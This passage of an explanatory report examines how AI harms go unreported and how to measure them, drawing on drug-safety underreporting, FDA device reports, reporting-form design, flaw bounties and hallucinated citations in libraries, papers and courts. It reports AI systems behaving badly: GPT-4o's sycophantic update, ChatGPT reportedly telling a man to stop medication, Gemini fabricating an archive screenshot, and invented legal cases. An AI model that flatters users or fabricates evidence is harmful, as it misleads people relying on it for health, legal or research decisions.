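Even after staff recorded an event, the hospital often did not report it externally. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of the 94 events the hospitals had clearly captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body, and they reported five.

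Trained staff in these hospitals cared for the patients and wrote notes about them, but did not recognize many of the events as harm. Years later, reviewers with a clear definition of harm found it in the same patients' records. Chatbot conversations could similarly contain evidence of harm that the user missed but an expert would recognize.

### Reports about medical devices that use AI

Regulators already collect reports about some AI systems. The US Food and Drug Administration's MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database holds reports of deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, and of malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report these events, while patients and individual clinicians may do so voluntarily. Each report includes the type of event and usually a written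 account of it.

A team at Macquarie University analyzed 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Manufacturers filed 241 of them, and only 14 were voluntary. Mammography systems accounted for 184. Most events involved poor or missing input data, such as a scan that stopped halfway, rather than a mistake by the algorithm. Sixteen percent of the reports described actual harm. The team traced only 18 events to the way people used a device, but ten of these (56%) harmed a patient, compared with 13% of the events traced to the device itself.

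Some of the people harmed were consumers. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes people whose home heart monitors showed a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack, which the monitors could not detect. Some of them delayed getting help because of the reading. The monitors may have been working correctly, since the heart can beat in a normal rhythm during a heart attack. These users found out that they had misunderstood the reading because the effects of a heart attack eventually become apparent.

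The 266 reports do not show how often such devices cause harm. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) points out that such reports include no measure of exposure and rarely separate the AI's role from that of the hardware, the data or the user. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), a review of 429 reports, judged that AI might have contributed to the events in 108 of them. Another 148 contained too little information to tell.

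*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five products accounted for more than 98% of them. Those products might be unusually faulty or popular, or their makers might be unusually conscientious about reporting. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. Two events were classified as deaths in the database, but neither report gave any reason to blame the device.

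Filling in reports more carefully would fix some of this, but Babic and colleagues also describe failures that a report about a single patient cannot show. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a certain disease, and only 30 of them have it. No individual result proves that the device is wrong, because even a perfect device would give an 80% chance to some people who don't have the disease. Finding the fault requires comparing all 100 predictions with the diagnoses.

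A device may also become less accurate when a hospital starts using it for a different kind of patient, or make more mistakes for one ethnic group than for another. It may give very different results for two similar patients, which nobody can notice by looking at only one of them. Chatbots can fail this way too. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, two users got opposite advice about a brain hemorrhage, and neither could see the other's answer.

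A lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found no matching entry for 826 of them in either MAUDE or a collection of European safety notices. Manufacturers still recalled 22 of those 826, more than half of all 43 recalls. Reports are informative, though, since eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources were recalled. Part of this link is automatic, because manufacturers publish European safety notices when they take corrective action.

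### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Mittmann and colleagues could look for unreported cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a drug reaction, because it has a name, a diagnosis code and hospital units that treat it. Wrong answers from a chatbot have no such code or units. Even when a chatbot's false reassurance delays a diagnosis, the medical record will probably not mention the chatbot.

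In other ways, chatbots are easier to study than drugs. Drug-safety researchers often have to reconstruct what a patient took and when, but the company behind an assistant usually has the exact question and answer and knows how many questions people asked. It could have experts read a random sample of these exchanges without relying on anyone's memory.

But a transcript doesn't show what the user did next, such as whether they took a dangerous dose the chatbot suggested. The doctors in the bromide case saw the harm but never saw the conversation. For most harm from chatbots, one party has the chatbot's answer, another sees the consequences, and nobody has linked the two.

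Counting bad answers is also different from counting injuries. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no serious adverse events related to the system and no significant difference in how often treatment failed. The clinicians could reject bad advice, which someone asking alone at home may be unable to do. Any estimate of the share of AI failures that go unreported therefore depends on whether a failure means a harmful answer, a harmful answer that someone followed, or an injury.

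### Why 94% is not a multiplier

If 94% of drug reactions go unreported, the actual number is about 17 times the number reported. Reporting rates vary too widely for this multiplier to be reliable even for drugs, let alone for AI incidents. A count of 100 reports would represent about 140 cases at the Australian hospital's reporting rate for severe skin reactions, and 1.7 million at the rate for the glaucoma drop.

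The 94% figure covers only reactions that an intensive search found and leaves out any that the search missed. This is a further problem for AI, where failures that nobody notices may be the largest group.

The hypothetical medicines assistant, with its 2,000 dangerous answers and five reports a month, shows how far off the multiplier could be. If the company behind it assumed that 94% of cases go unreported, it would estimate about 83 dangerous answers. It would also assume that the 78 unreported ones resembled the five it knew about. Since nine in ten reports concern failures that show quickly, it would expect about 75 of those, when there are 200, and no failures that never show, when there are 1,000. Using the multiplier also means counting every report as genuine, although news coverage can prompt many doubtful ones.

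The company would do better to measure its own rate, and it could do so by comparing rates, as Contreras-Salinas and colleagues did with doses. If pharmacists read 50,000 randomly chosen answers, they could expect to find 100 dangerous ones, or 2,000 per million. Users send five reports per million answers, so the underreporting rate would be 99.75%. Matching individual cases, as in the Canadian study, would hardly work, because with one report for every 400 dangerous answers, users would probably have reported none of the 100. The 99.75% figure would hold only for this assistant and only for errors that a pharmacist can recognize from the conversation, and the company would have to measure it again whenever it changed the model or the report button.

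## Building a reporting channel that does not ask users to judge correctness

Most assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A user can press thumbs-down because an answer was rude or too long, but would have to know the right dose to press it because the dose was wrong. A button labeled "Report a medical error" would also require the user to recognize the error.

But users do know why they asked, what they did afterwards and how they have felt since. Suppose a man who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks the hypothetical medicines assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for his back, and it says yes. Ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to a dangerous level. Two weeks later his hands are shaking. He probably won't press thumbs-down, because the answer was clear and his back feels better. But he could easily report that he takes lithium, started ibuprofen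 after asking the assistant and now has shaky hands. A pharmacist who read this would suspect the problem at once, even though he never said the answer was wrong.

Good questions for a reporting form are about things the user did, saw or heard. "What did you do after reading the answer?" and "Has anything changed since?" work better than "Was the answer accurate?" and "Did the assistant harm you?" Users who lack the expertise to judge an answer can still pass on an expert's judgment if the form includes a question such as "Has a doctor or pharmacist told you anything different?"

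### From single reports to a pattern

One man's shaky hands could have many causes, so somebody has to compare his report with others. Dai and colleagues call their method for this *aggregated individual reporting*. For the medicines assistant it could work as follows:

1. The company decides which product the reports are about (the *evaluated system*), in this case the assistant, and records which version gave each answer.
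2. It decides who may report (the *affected population*). This could include users' relatives as well as users.
3. An organization takes charge of the reports (the *administrator*). Here it is the company's own drug-safety team.
4. People send *individual reports* about specific experiences, as the man with shaky hands might.
5. The team *aggregates* the reports over time, for example by drug, symptom and version of the assistant.
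6. Certain patterns trigger an *action*. If three reports in a month involve lithium and a painkiller, pharmacists put 50 versions of the question to the assistant. If it fails, the company corrects it and warns everyone who received a similar answer.

Many complaint systems stop after the fourth step. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the banks concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from its complaint database, although researchers have found worrying trends in it. The staff of VAERS, the vaccine reporting system, do look for patterns, but how they group the reports matters. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients, and later analysis of VAERS reports suggested that the extra risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking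 down the reports by demographic group would have confirmed this sooner. A form for the medicines assistant should therefore include age and sex, even though they are not informative in a single report.

In 2020 and 2021, volunteers used a browser extension from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Reporting regret requires no expertise. The reports showed that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything.

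### Programs for researchers who find flaws

AI companies already run *flaw disclosure* programs, through which outside researchers report weaknesses. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behavior that allow a system to violate a policy about safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if no one has been harmed yet. OpenAI runs a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI may also pay for a flaw outside the program's listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has "discrete remediation steps".

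These programs suit people who know they have found a flaw. A researcher can repeat the failure, explain it and perhaps suggest a fix, so the company can act on a single report. The man with shaky hands can do none of this, and his report may mean little until others arrive, but he may run into a failure that no researcher thought to look for. A company needs both channels, and the researchers' form would work poorly for patients.

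Even researchers find reporting difficult. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had seven to 53 fields, and found that many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed. Most of the forms recorded only the model's name or left other details to free text, but developers also need the version, the user's location and whether the person used a website, an app or another company's product.

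Longpre and colleagues' own system, FLARE-AI, starts with three yes-or-no questions and then shows only the fields that apply. Six fields are compulsory, and the reporter can send the finished report to several organizations at once. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and complained about unclear terms and the lack of an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system brings in more reports. Patients would probably struggle more than the security researchers did, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that little work exists on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report.

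### How OpenAI approved and then withdrew a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

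OpenAI then ran automated tests of the update's behavior. The results were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test comparing the update with the existing version, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the favorable test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

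The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained online, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal data and user feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

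OpenAI does not say how much the public complaints contributed to this decision, but in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it thanks everyone who spoke up. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter served as an improvised form of aggregation by showing how many people had the same complaint.

Besides being widespread and funny, this flaw was easy to demonstrate. Anyone could produce an example within a minute by telling ChatGPT a terrible idea, and people who saw the screenshot needed no expertise to find the praise absurd. The change was also sudden, so users could compare the new answers with those from the week before. By contrast, a screenshot of the advice to take ibuprofen with lithium would look like any other helpful answer. Every earlier version of the assistant might also have given the same advice, so there might be no sudden change to notice and no better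 version to restore.

At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. National magazines covered these accounts, but Dai and colleagues found no similarly decisive response from OpenAI. The obvious reason is that the problem was harder to fix. They speculate that Reddit's long personal stories also made a pattern harder to see.

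People complain online about wrong answers when they recognize them. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots and found that problems with validity and reliability came up more often than any other kind.

### Why a transcript needs a note from the user

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) tested a form that links a conversation to the user's own account of it. Through a browser extension, ChatGPT users describe a conversation and its purpose, write how it went, paste a link to it and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Over two weeks, 26 college students submitted 206 reports. The researchers discarded 12 because the link no longer worked. A company could avoid this by saving a copy of the conversation when the report arrives.

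The students gave the remaining 194 conversations an average rating of 4.19, and rated 80% of them 4 or 5. Two researchers read each student's notes and then the transcript, and counted a failure only if the notes or the rating suggested that the student had not achieved their goal. They found failures in 45 conversations (23%).

The researchers could understand most of these failures only by reading the transcript together with the note. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave the conversation a 4. The transcript looked productive, but the student wrote in the note that the answers were helpful but inaccurate about 10% of the time, including in their citations. In 11 of the 45 cases, the researchers could not tell what had gone wrong even with both, but they still knew that the student was dissatisfied.

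ChatGPT's true failure rate could be higher or lower than 23%, because the students chose which conversations to report. They also mostly reported failures that were easy to see. In 15 cases ChatGPT misunderstood the request, and in ten it produced nothing usable after repeated attempts. Only seven cases involved factual errors. Students rated those seven 3.57 on average, compared with 2.80 for the misunderstandings, perhaps because they noticed only some of the errors. Ojewale and colleagues treat seven as a minimum, since a student who believed a false statement would have had no reason to report it.

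Their form would need changes before it could work for medicines. Students used the note to say whether ChatGPT had met their expectations and been helpful, confusing or surprising. These are still opinions, and students could give them before they had acted on anything.

### Choosing who receives the reports

A developer that collects reports about its own assistant can look up the version, find similar conversations and fix the fault. It can also ignore the reports or keep its findings secret. A *deployer*, such as a hospital that buys an assistant for its patients, cannot retrain the model, but it can restrict what people use it for and pressure the supplier. An independent body can publish what it finds or support a lawsuit. But it may know only what people send in, and Dai and colleagues warn that many such projects close when their funding runs out.

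Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical US industries. They found that regulators can use reports from the public to make products safer, but that people who fear punishment may be more willing to trust an agency that can't punish them. They also point out that some AI developers have no channel for users to report harm. For the medicines assistant, it would make sense to send each report to both the company, which could act quickly, and an independent body, which would know if the company didn't.

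A confidential report, in which the recipient knows the reporter's identity but does not pass it on, is usually a better default than an anonymous one, because the recipient can ask the reporter what happened next. The channel should still accept anonymous reports from people who insist on anonymity. A patient, for example, may not want a company to connect their name with bipolar disorder. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined accept anonymous reports.

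The reporting channel should attach the conversation automatically if the user agrees, because few people can reproduce an answer from memory. Users should see exactly what they will send and be able to remove parts of it. People should also be able to report without a transcript, because a user's relatives often don't have one.

Relatives may notice changes that the user does not. In March 2025, a woman in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication. Gizmodo obtained the complaint but could not verify it because the agency had removed identifying details. Someone in the son's position is unlikely to report the chatbot himself. A separate set of questions for relatives could cover what they saw, when it began and whether they read the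 conversation or only heard about it.

### What aviation offers people who report

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting program in 1975 and had NASA receive the reports to win people's trust. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) bars the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases that involve crimes or accidents. Pilots who broke a rule by mistake can also avoid a fine or suspension if they had no violations in the previous five years and can prove that they reported the event to NASA within ten days.

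Each report includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA can use the strip to ask them for more information, then stamps it and returns it as proof that they filed the report. NASA keeps no copy of the strip unless the report concerns a crime or accident. It employs active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics, so the reports reach people who understand them.

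Wei and Heim note that the program has received more than two million reports, but it has been hard to copy. NASA also runs a version for US railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would cooperate more, because they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information.

Aviation's reporting incentives address a different problem, since pilots often know that something went wrong but fear the consequences of admitting it. A promise not to punish would mean little to a patient who followed bad advice, because the patient has broken no rule. It might matter to a nurse who acted on a wrong answer at work.

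The medicines company could offer patients a pharmacist's opinion of the answer they received, which would be more useful than an automatic thank-you message. People could then use the channel when they were merely unsure, without having to claim that the assistant had done something wrong. The man with shaky hands would also learn that he should get his lithium level checked urgently. This service would cost far more, but it would give people a reason to report. The company could later tell them whether it had changed the assistant.

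### A form for the medicines assistant

The form below would open from a button marked "Tell us what happened". A notice at the top would tell people with severe symptoms to call emergency services instead of filling in the form.

| Question | Possible answers | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the answer about? | Me; someone I care for; someone else. Age and sex, if you wish | Separates relatives' reports and helps reveal which groups are at risk |
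| What were you trying to find out or decide? | Free text | Shows whether the assistant answered the right question |
| What did you do after reading the answer? | Started, stopped or changed a medicine; put off getting help; got help; nothing yet; something else | Separates a bad answer from one that somebody followed |
| What has happened since? | Nothing I noticed; a new or worse symptom; I needed treatment; I don't know. When did it start? | Gives a pharmacist something to compare with the answer |
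| Has a health professional told you anything different? | Yes (what did they tell you?); no; I haven't asked | Passes on an expert's judgment |
| Which other medicines does the person take? | Free text; I don't know | Reveals interactions that the conversation may not mention |
| May we read the conversation? | Yes; yes, after I remove parts; no; I don't have it | Lets a pharmacist check the exact words |
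| May we contact you now and again in four weeks? | Yes (contact details); no | Allows a reply and a follow-up |

Only the question about what the person did would be required. The software would add the date, the version and how the person reached the assistant. A pharmacist, not the user, would decide how serious the case was and whether the answer had contributed to it.

### Asking again later

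The main objection is that somebody still has to open the form. The man with shaky hands may blame the shaking on stress or too much coffee and never think of the assistant. In the earlier example, users did not notice 1,800 of the 2,000 dangerous answers, and better questions on a form they never see would not change that.

The company could instead write to all users four weeks after they asked about a medicine. If one in five replied, the replies would cover 400 dangerous answers and 199,600 others. If the company asked whether people had felt worse, perhaps 60 of the 400 would say yes, but so would 5% of the rest, or 9,980 people. Pharmacists who checked the answers those people had received would find one dangerous answer in every 167. If the company asked whether a professional had told them something different, perhaps 40 of the 400 would say yes, but only 0.5% of the rest, or 998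 people. Pharmacists would then find one dangerous answer in every 26, and the company would learn of 40 dangerous answers instead of the five that users now report.

These response rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. The shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues give some reason to be optimistic about delayed questions, though less for questions about medicines than for questions about televisions.

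A follow-up after four weeks would come too early to catch some harm and too late for people who had become too ill to reply. If the assistant wrongly told someone that a symptom was harmless, they might also reply that they did nothing and feel fine, which would look like a success until the disease was found. The company should therefore not count "nothing happened" as evidence that an answer was right.

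The company could still uncover some of these failures if the message encouraged people to show the answer to a pharmacist before anything went wrong. It could test this by including the suggestion in a random half of its messages and comparing how many errors each group reported.

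## Learning from librarians, archivists and courts

Some people show a librarian an AI answer without being asked, because they want a book or article it mentions. If the item doesn't exist, the librarian's search usually reveals this, even when the patron never doubted the answer or didn't know that an AI had written it.

Similarly, when a litigant cites an earlier decision in court, the other side's lawyer has to find and read it to respond.

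### What libraries and archives report

The best-known figure comes from Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports the library's estimate that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, and says that some of these include false citations. Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* changed "some" to "often". The 15% is an estimate of chatbot-written questions, not of false citations. If a chatbot wrote 30 of the 200 emails a library received, and six of those 30 contained a false citation, chatbots wrote 15% of the emails, but only 3% were chatbot-written emails with a false citation. The total share of emails with false citations could also be higher than 15%, because other patrons may have pasted a chatbot's false citation into an email they wrote themselves.

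Most of the other evidence contains no numbers. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs large historical archives, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots invent catalog numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University says in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* that false references have become harder to spot. That interview later became a report in the AI Incident Database. In England, the Law Society's *Our library team look at increasingly common enquiries* describes more requests to check whether legal citations are real.

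In *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, Jinio and Lastimosa analyzed 19 comments that library workers posted on Reddit in April 2026 in reply to the researchers' questions. They conclude that reference work is shifting towards slow verification of plausible but inaccurate information. A small group of volunteers can describe this work but can't show how common it is. A survey that HSLI, an association of health librarians in Illinois, advertised to its members was meant to help find that out, with separate questionnaires for reference staff and interlibrary loan staff. However, respondents who don't keep records have to answer from memory.

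Librarians clearly get these requests, but it is harder to say whether they get more or fewer as models improve. Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, expected requests for nonexistent articles to decline as the problem became better known, but they kept coming.

### How a librarian checks a reference

In 2023 a researcher asked the Library of Virginia for a journal article from the 1970s. Rebecca Schneider describes the search on the library's blog. Her colleague had already checked the journal itself and online indexes. Schneider tried JSTOR, a database of academic articles, and WorldCat, a combined catalog of libraries around the world. She then went through the endnotes of the author's books while her colleague searched printed bibliographies.

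The journal, issue and date were all real, and the author was a noted legal historian. Finally Schneider returned to the only piece that cited the article, a short history on a news website, and recognized the style of ChatGPT. Two of the piece's three listed sources did not exist. The website had not disclosed using AI, so its readers had no reason to be suspicious.

Schneider thinks she should have read that piece carefully at the start. After asking where a reference came from, a librarian can search for the exact title and then open the journal issue that should contain it. Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, told Retraction Watch that she did this for two articles a colleague could not find, and found other articles in their place. Both references came from a paper in a Springer Nature journal. She checked the rest of its reference list and found that 12 of the 14 sources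 did not exist.

A citation can be false even if its link works. A college library guide from AACC explains that the cited DOI, an article's permanent identifier, may belong to a different article, so the title, year and page numbers have to match too. Ojala recommends searching Google Scholar for the exact title, but warns that false citations also appear there.

A failed search also doesn't prove that an AI invented the item. Patrons misremember titles, and Schneider once worked out that someone asking for "Chicago in Black and White" wanted *The Devil in the White City*. Eddie Kristan, another reference librarian, becomes suspicious when a supposed book is missing from both his catalog and WorldCat, but he allows that it could be a homemade magazine or a broadcast (quoted in beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*).

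Falls says it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique archival record does not exist. Even with an article, Marcyk says she cannot definitively prove that it doesn't exist, only that it is missing from where she would expect to find it. For an article, that place is a few pages of one issue, and many libraries may have copies. A letter may exist only once, in a box that the catalog describes in a single line. If staff can't find a record, the reference may be incomplete or another institution may hold the document, so the ICRC suggests looking into the reference's administrative history.

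A chatbot can also produce false evidence that a record exists. *My 'methodology' was a series of errors*, in Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine, describes a woman who was looking for a probate record and got incorrect UK National Archives references from Google's Gemini. When she asked for an image of the search result, Gemini made a fake screenshot of the archives' website, with another wrong number and "Archives" misspelled.

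### When the patron trusts the chatbot more

In its notice, the ICRC assures readers that a missing record doesn't mean the organization is withholding information. Alison Macrina of the Library Freedom Project says early survey results suggest that patrons increasingly trust their chatbots. She also says librarians describe people getting defensive about a chatbot's recommendations. The evidence for outright disbelief is weaker than some headlines imply. Gizmodo attributes the claim of disbelief to Falls, but Vergano's article, which Gizmodo was summarizing, does not mention it.

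A patron who doesn't believe the librarian may go on relying on the answer, and the librarian may spend another hour searching to satisfy the patron. It may help to open the journal at the page where the article should be, because anyone can see that a different article is there without trusting the librarian. Archivists often have no such page to show, but they can still ask what the patron hoped to learn from the record and look for a real source about it.

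### False references in published papers

Researchers can count false references in published papers by looking up millions of titles automatically. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They first searched for each title in two large academic databases and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove items that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, and cleaned up badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, and they searched for those titles in Google Scholar.

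Some references still had no match. Papers from before ChatGPT also have unmatched references, because they contain typos or cite obscure works that the databases lack. The researchers therefore used the pre-ChatGPT rate as a baseline and attributed only the increase above it to AI. If 1.0% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4% had none afterwards, they would estimate that AI invented 0.4% of references.

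| Collection | References checked | Estimated false share, August 2025 | Estimated false references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (preprints in social science, law and humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles, 10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

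The rates of false references began their steepest rise in mid-2024 and were still climbing in August 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 false references for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 2025 rates may not hold for papers written now.

The method attributes the whole increase to AI, which would be wrong if authors had become more careless. But papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more false references, so AI is probably the main cause. The estimate may well be too low, because the researchers counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. A false reference that spread from paper to paper would therefore be counted as real.

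Expert readers missed most of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the false references remained after publication. A peer reviewer can judge a paper without looking up everything it cites, and most affected papers contain only a few false references. If one of a paper's 40 references is false, a reviewer who looks up five at random will miss it seven times out of eight. Waite found the false references in the Springer Nature paper because somebody wanted to read two of them.

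Senior authors on affected papers also had 27% to 73% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers. Less experienced authors may be less able to recognize a title that doesn't belong in their field.

### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects court decisions about material invented by AI in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on such material, with some exceptions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The database therefore omits filings where nobody noticed the problem and those where a judge ignored a false citation without mentioning it.

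Charlotin had found 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations worldwide by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). This is a count of decisions, and coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. Lee (2026) keeps a separate British list, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, that includes suspected cases.

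Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. That is plausible, but he also finds some decisions late, and this delay could explain much of the apparent fall in the latest figures. The database held 1,455 cases on May 17. If the quarterly figures go by date of decision and the second quarter's decisions were evenly spread, the current total includes about 1,630 from before that date, so he would have added about 175 of them later. Decisions also come some time after the filings they concern, and nobody can turn the count into an error rate without knowing how many filings used AI.

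In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers suing an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions. The lawyers who had cited them defended them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Opposing lawyers have an incentive that peer reviewers lack, since exposing a false citation can help them win. Checking is also getting easier. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that looks up a citation, and a version for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. New court rules in one state require filers to verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*,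 2026).

More than 800 of the cases involve lawyers, but most involve people representing themselves, who often cannot judge what a chatbot tells them about the law. The check can come too late for them. In 2023 a county court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a self-represented litigant who had cited two invented cases, and ordered the litigant to pay legal fees and costs.

### A library that runs its own assistant

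Librarians who trace a false reference to ChatGPT cannot see how ChatGPT produced it or prevent the next one. Carnegie Mellon University's libraries have more control because they built their own assistant, ScottAI. CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) describes a user who asked ScottAI in February 2026 whether the libraries offered an audiobook streaming service. ScottAI said yes, and repeated this when the user questioned the answer. It had found a 2019 news article on the libraries' website and treated it as current.

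The staff knew which services they offered, so they could recognize the error without an outside expert. They also had the conversation, which let them trace the answer to the old article. Haoyong Lan, the librarian who leads the project, later connected ScottAI to live sources such as the library catalog, so it no longer depends only on web pages and frequently asked questions. Librarians also test it with questions from their own subjects. When they find a weak answer, Lan checks the conversation for the cause, and staff have corrected outdated web pages as a result.

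ScottAI had 1,414 sessions in its first year, about four a day, so one librarian could read them all. No one could do that for ChatGPT. But a search for nonexistent sources would have missed the audiobook error, because the 2019 article was real.

### A log for the reference desk

Libraries could replace some of their estimates with counts by recording five things about each request. These entries are invented:

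| Request | Assistant named | Check made | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article on legal history | None; found on a news website | Exact title, journal issue, WorldCat | Not where it should be | 50 |
| Novel by a well-known author | ChatGPT | Catalog, WorldCat, author's website | Not where it should be | 5 |
| Letter from 1863 | Gemini | Catalog, two boxes | Unresolved | 120 |
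| Article on sleep | ChatGPT | Exact title | Found, but the year was wrong | 8 |
| Article on soil | Patron preferred not to say | Exact title | Found as cited | 2 |

When a librarian can't find an item, "not where it should be" is a more accurate description than "invented by AI", because the librarian may not know whether AI invented it. Asking "Where did you find this?" will get better answers than "Did you use AI?", because some patrons won't know whether they did and students may worry about admitting it. Asking where the patron found the item also helps librarians catch errors that arrive through other people. Kristan told 404 Media that patrons asked him for nonexistent books after special editions of two newspapers printed an AI-generated summer reading list.

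Staff should log every request for a specific item, including those they find at once, because a list of only the suspicious requests doesn't show what share of all requests they make up. A busy desk could do this for one week every three months. If it logged 160 requests and eight items were not where they should be, it could report 5% and compare that with the next quarter. It could also report the time requests take, since a count treats them all alike. In the table, the letter takes up 120 of the 185 minutes.

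A request can reveal an illness, a lawsuit or a family secret, so the log should leave out the patron's name and describe the subject only in general terms. The false citation is worth keeping in a separate list, without personal details, so that colleagues who get the same request don't have to repeat the search. Libraries could share these lists with each other, but publishing them might put more false titles into search engines.

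Libraries check references for AI companies' customers at no cost to the companies. Courts can at least make careless filers pay. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Judge Linda Kevins of New York complained in a ruling that invented citations waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money. Libraries cannot fine anybody, and Falls expects hers to limit the time it spends verifying information. This would leave more archival requests unresolved, and the log should show when staff stopped because of the limit. Some AI companies already pay outside researchers who find flaws, and they could also pay libraries to check references.

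### Real sources that do not support the answer

Librarians are good at catching citations to works that do not exist, which Tay (2025) calls ghost references in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, but bad at catching citations to real works that don't support the claim. If a chatbot misdescribes a real article about sleep, the librarian finds the article, hands it over and would log the request as "found as cited". The patron may never read the article, or may not notice the difference. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than invented titles and harder to detect.

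Courts do better because the opposing lawyer reads the cited case. A Social Science Space analysis of Charlotin's database found that fabricated citations were the most common problem, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Even a correction may not solve the problem. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

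If assistants invent fewer sources but still misdescribe real ones, library logs will overstate the gain in accuracy. A library could look for misdescribed sources by asking some patrons what the assistant told them about an article and comparing their answers with the text. If patrons requested 100 articles a month on an assistant's recommendation and each comparison took 15 minutes, checking every tenth article would take two and a half hours a month. A librarian could check a simple claim about what an article covers, but would probably need to ask a clinician about a claim such as whether a drug is safe after bowel surgery.

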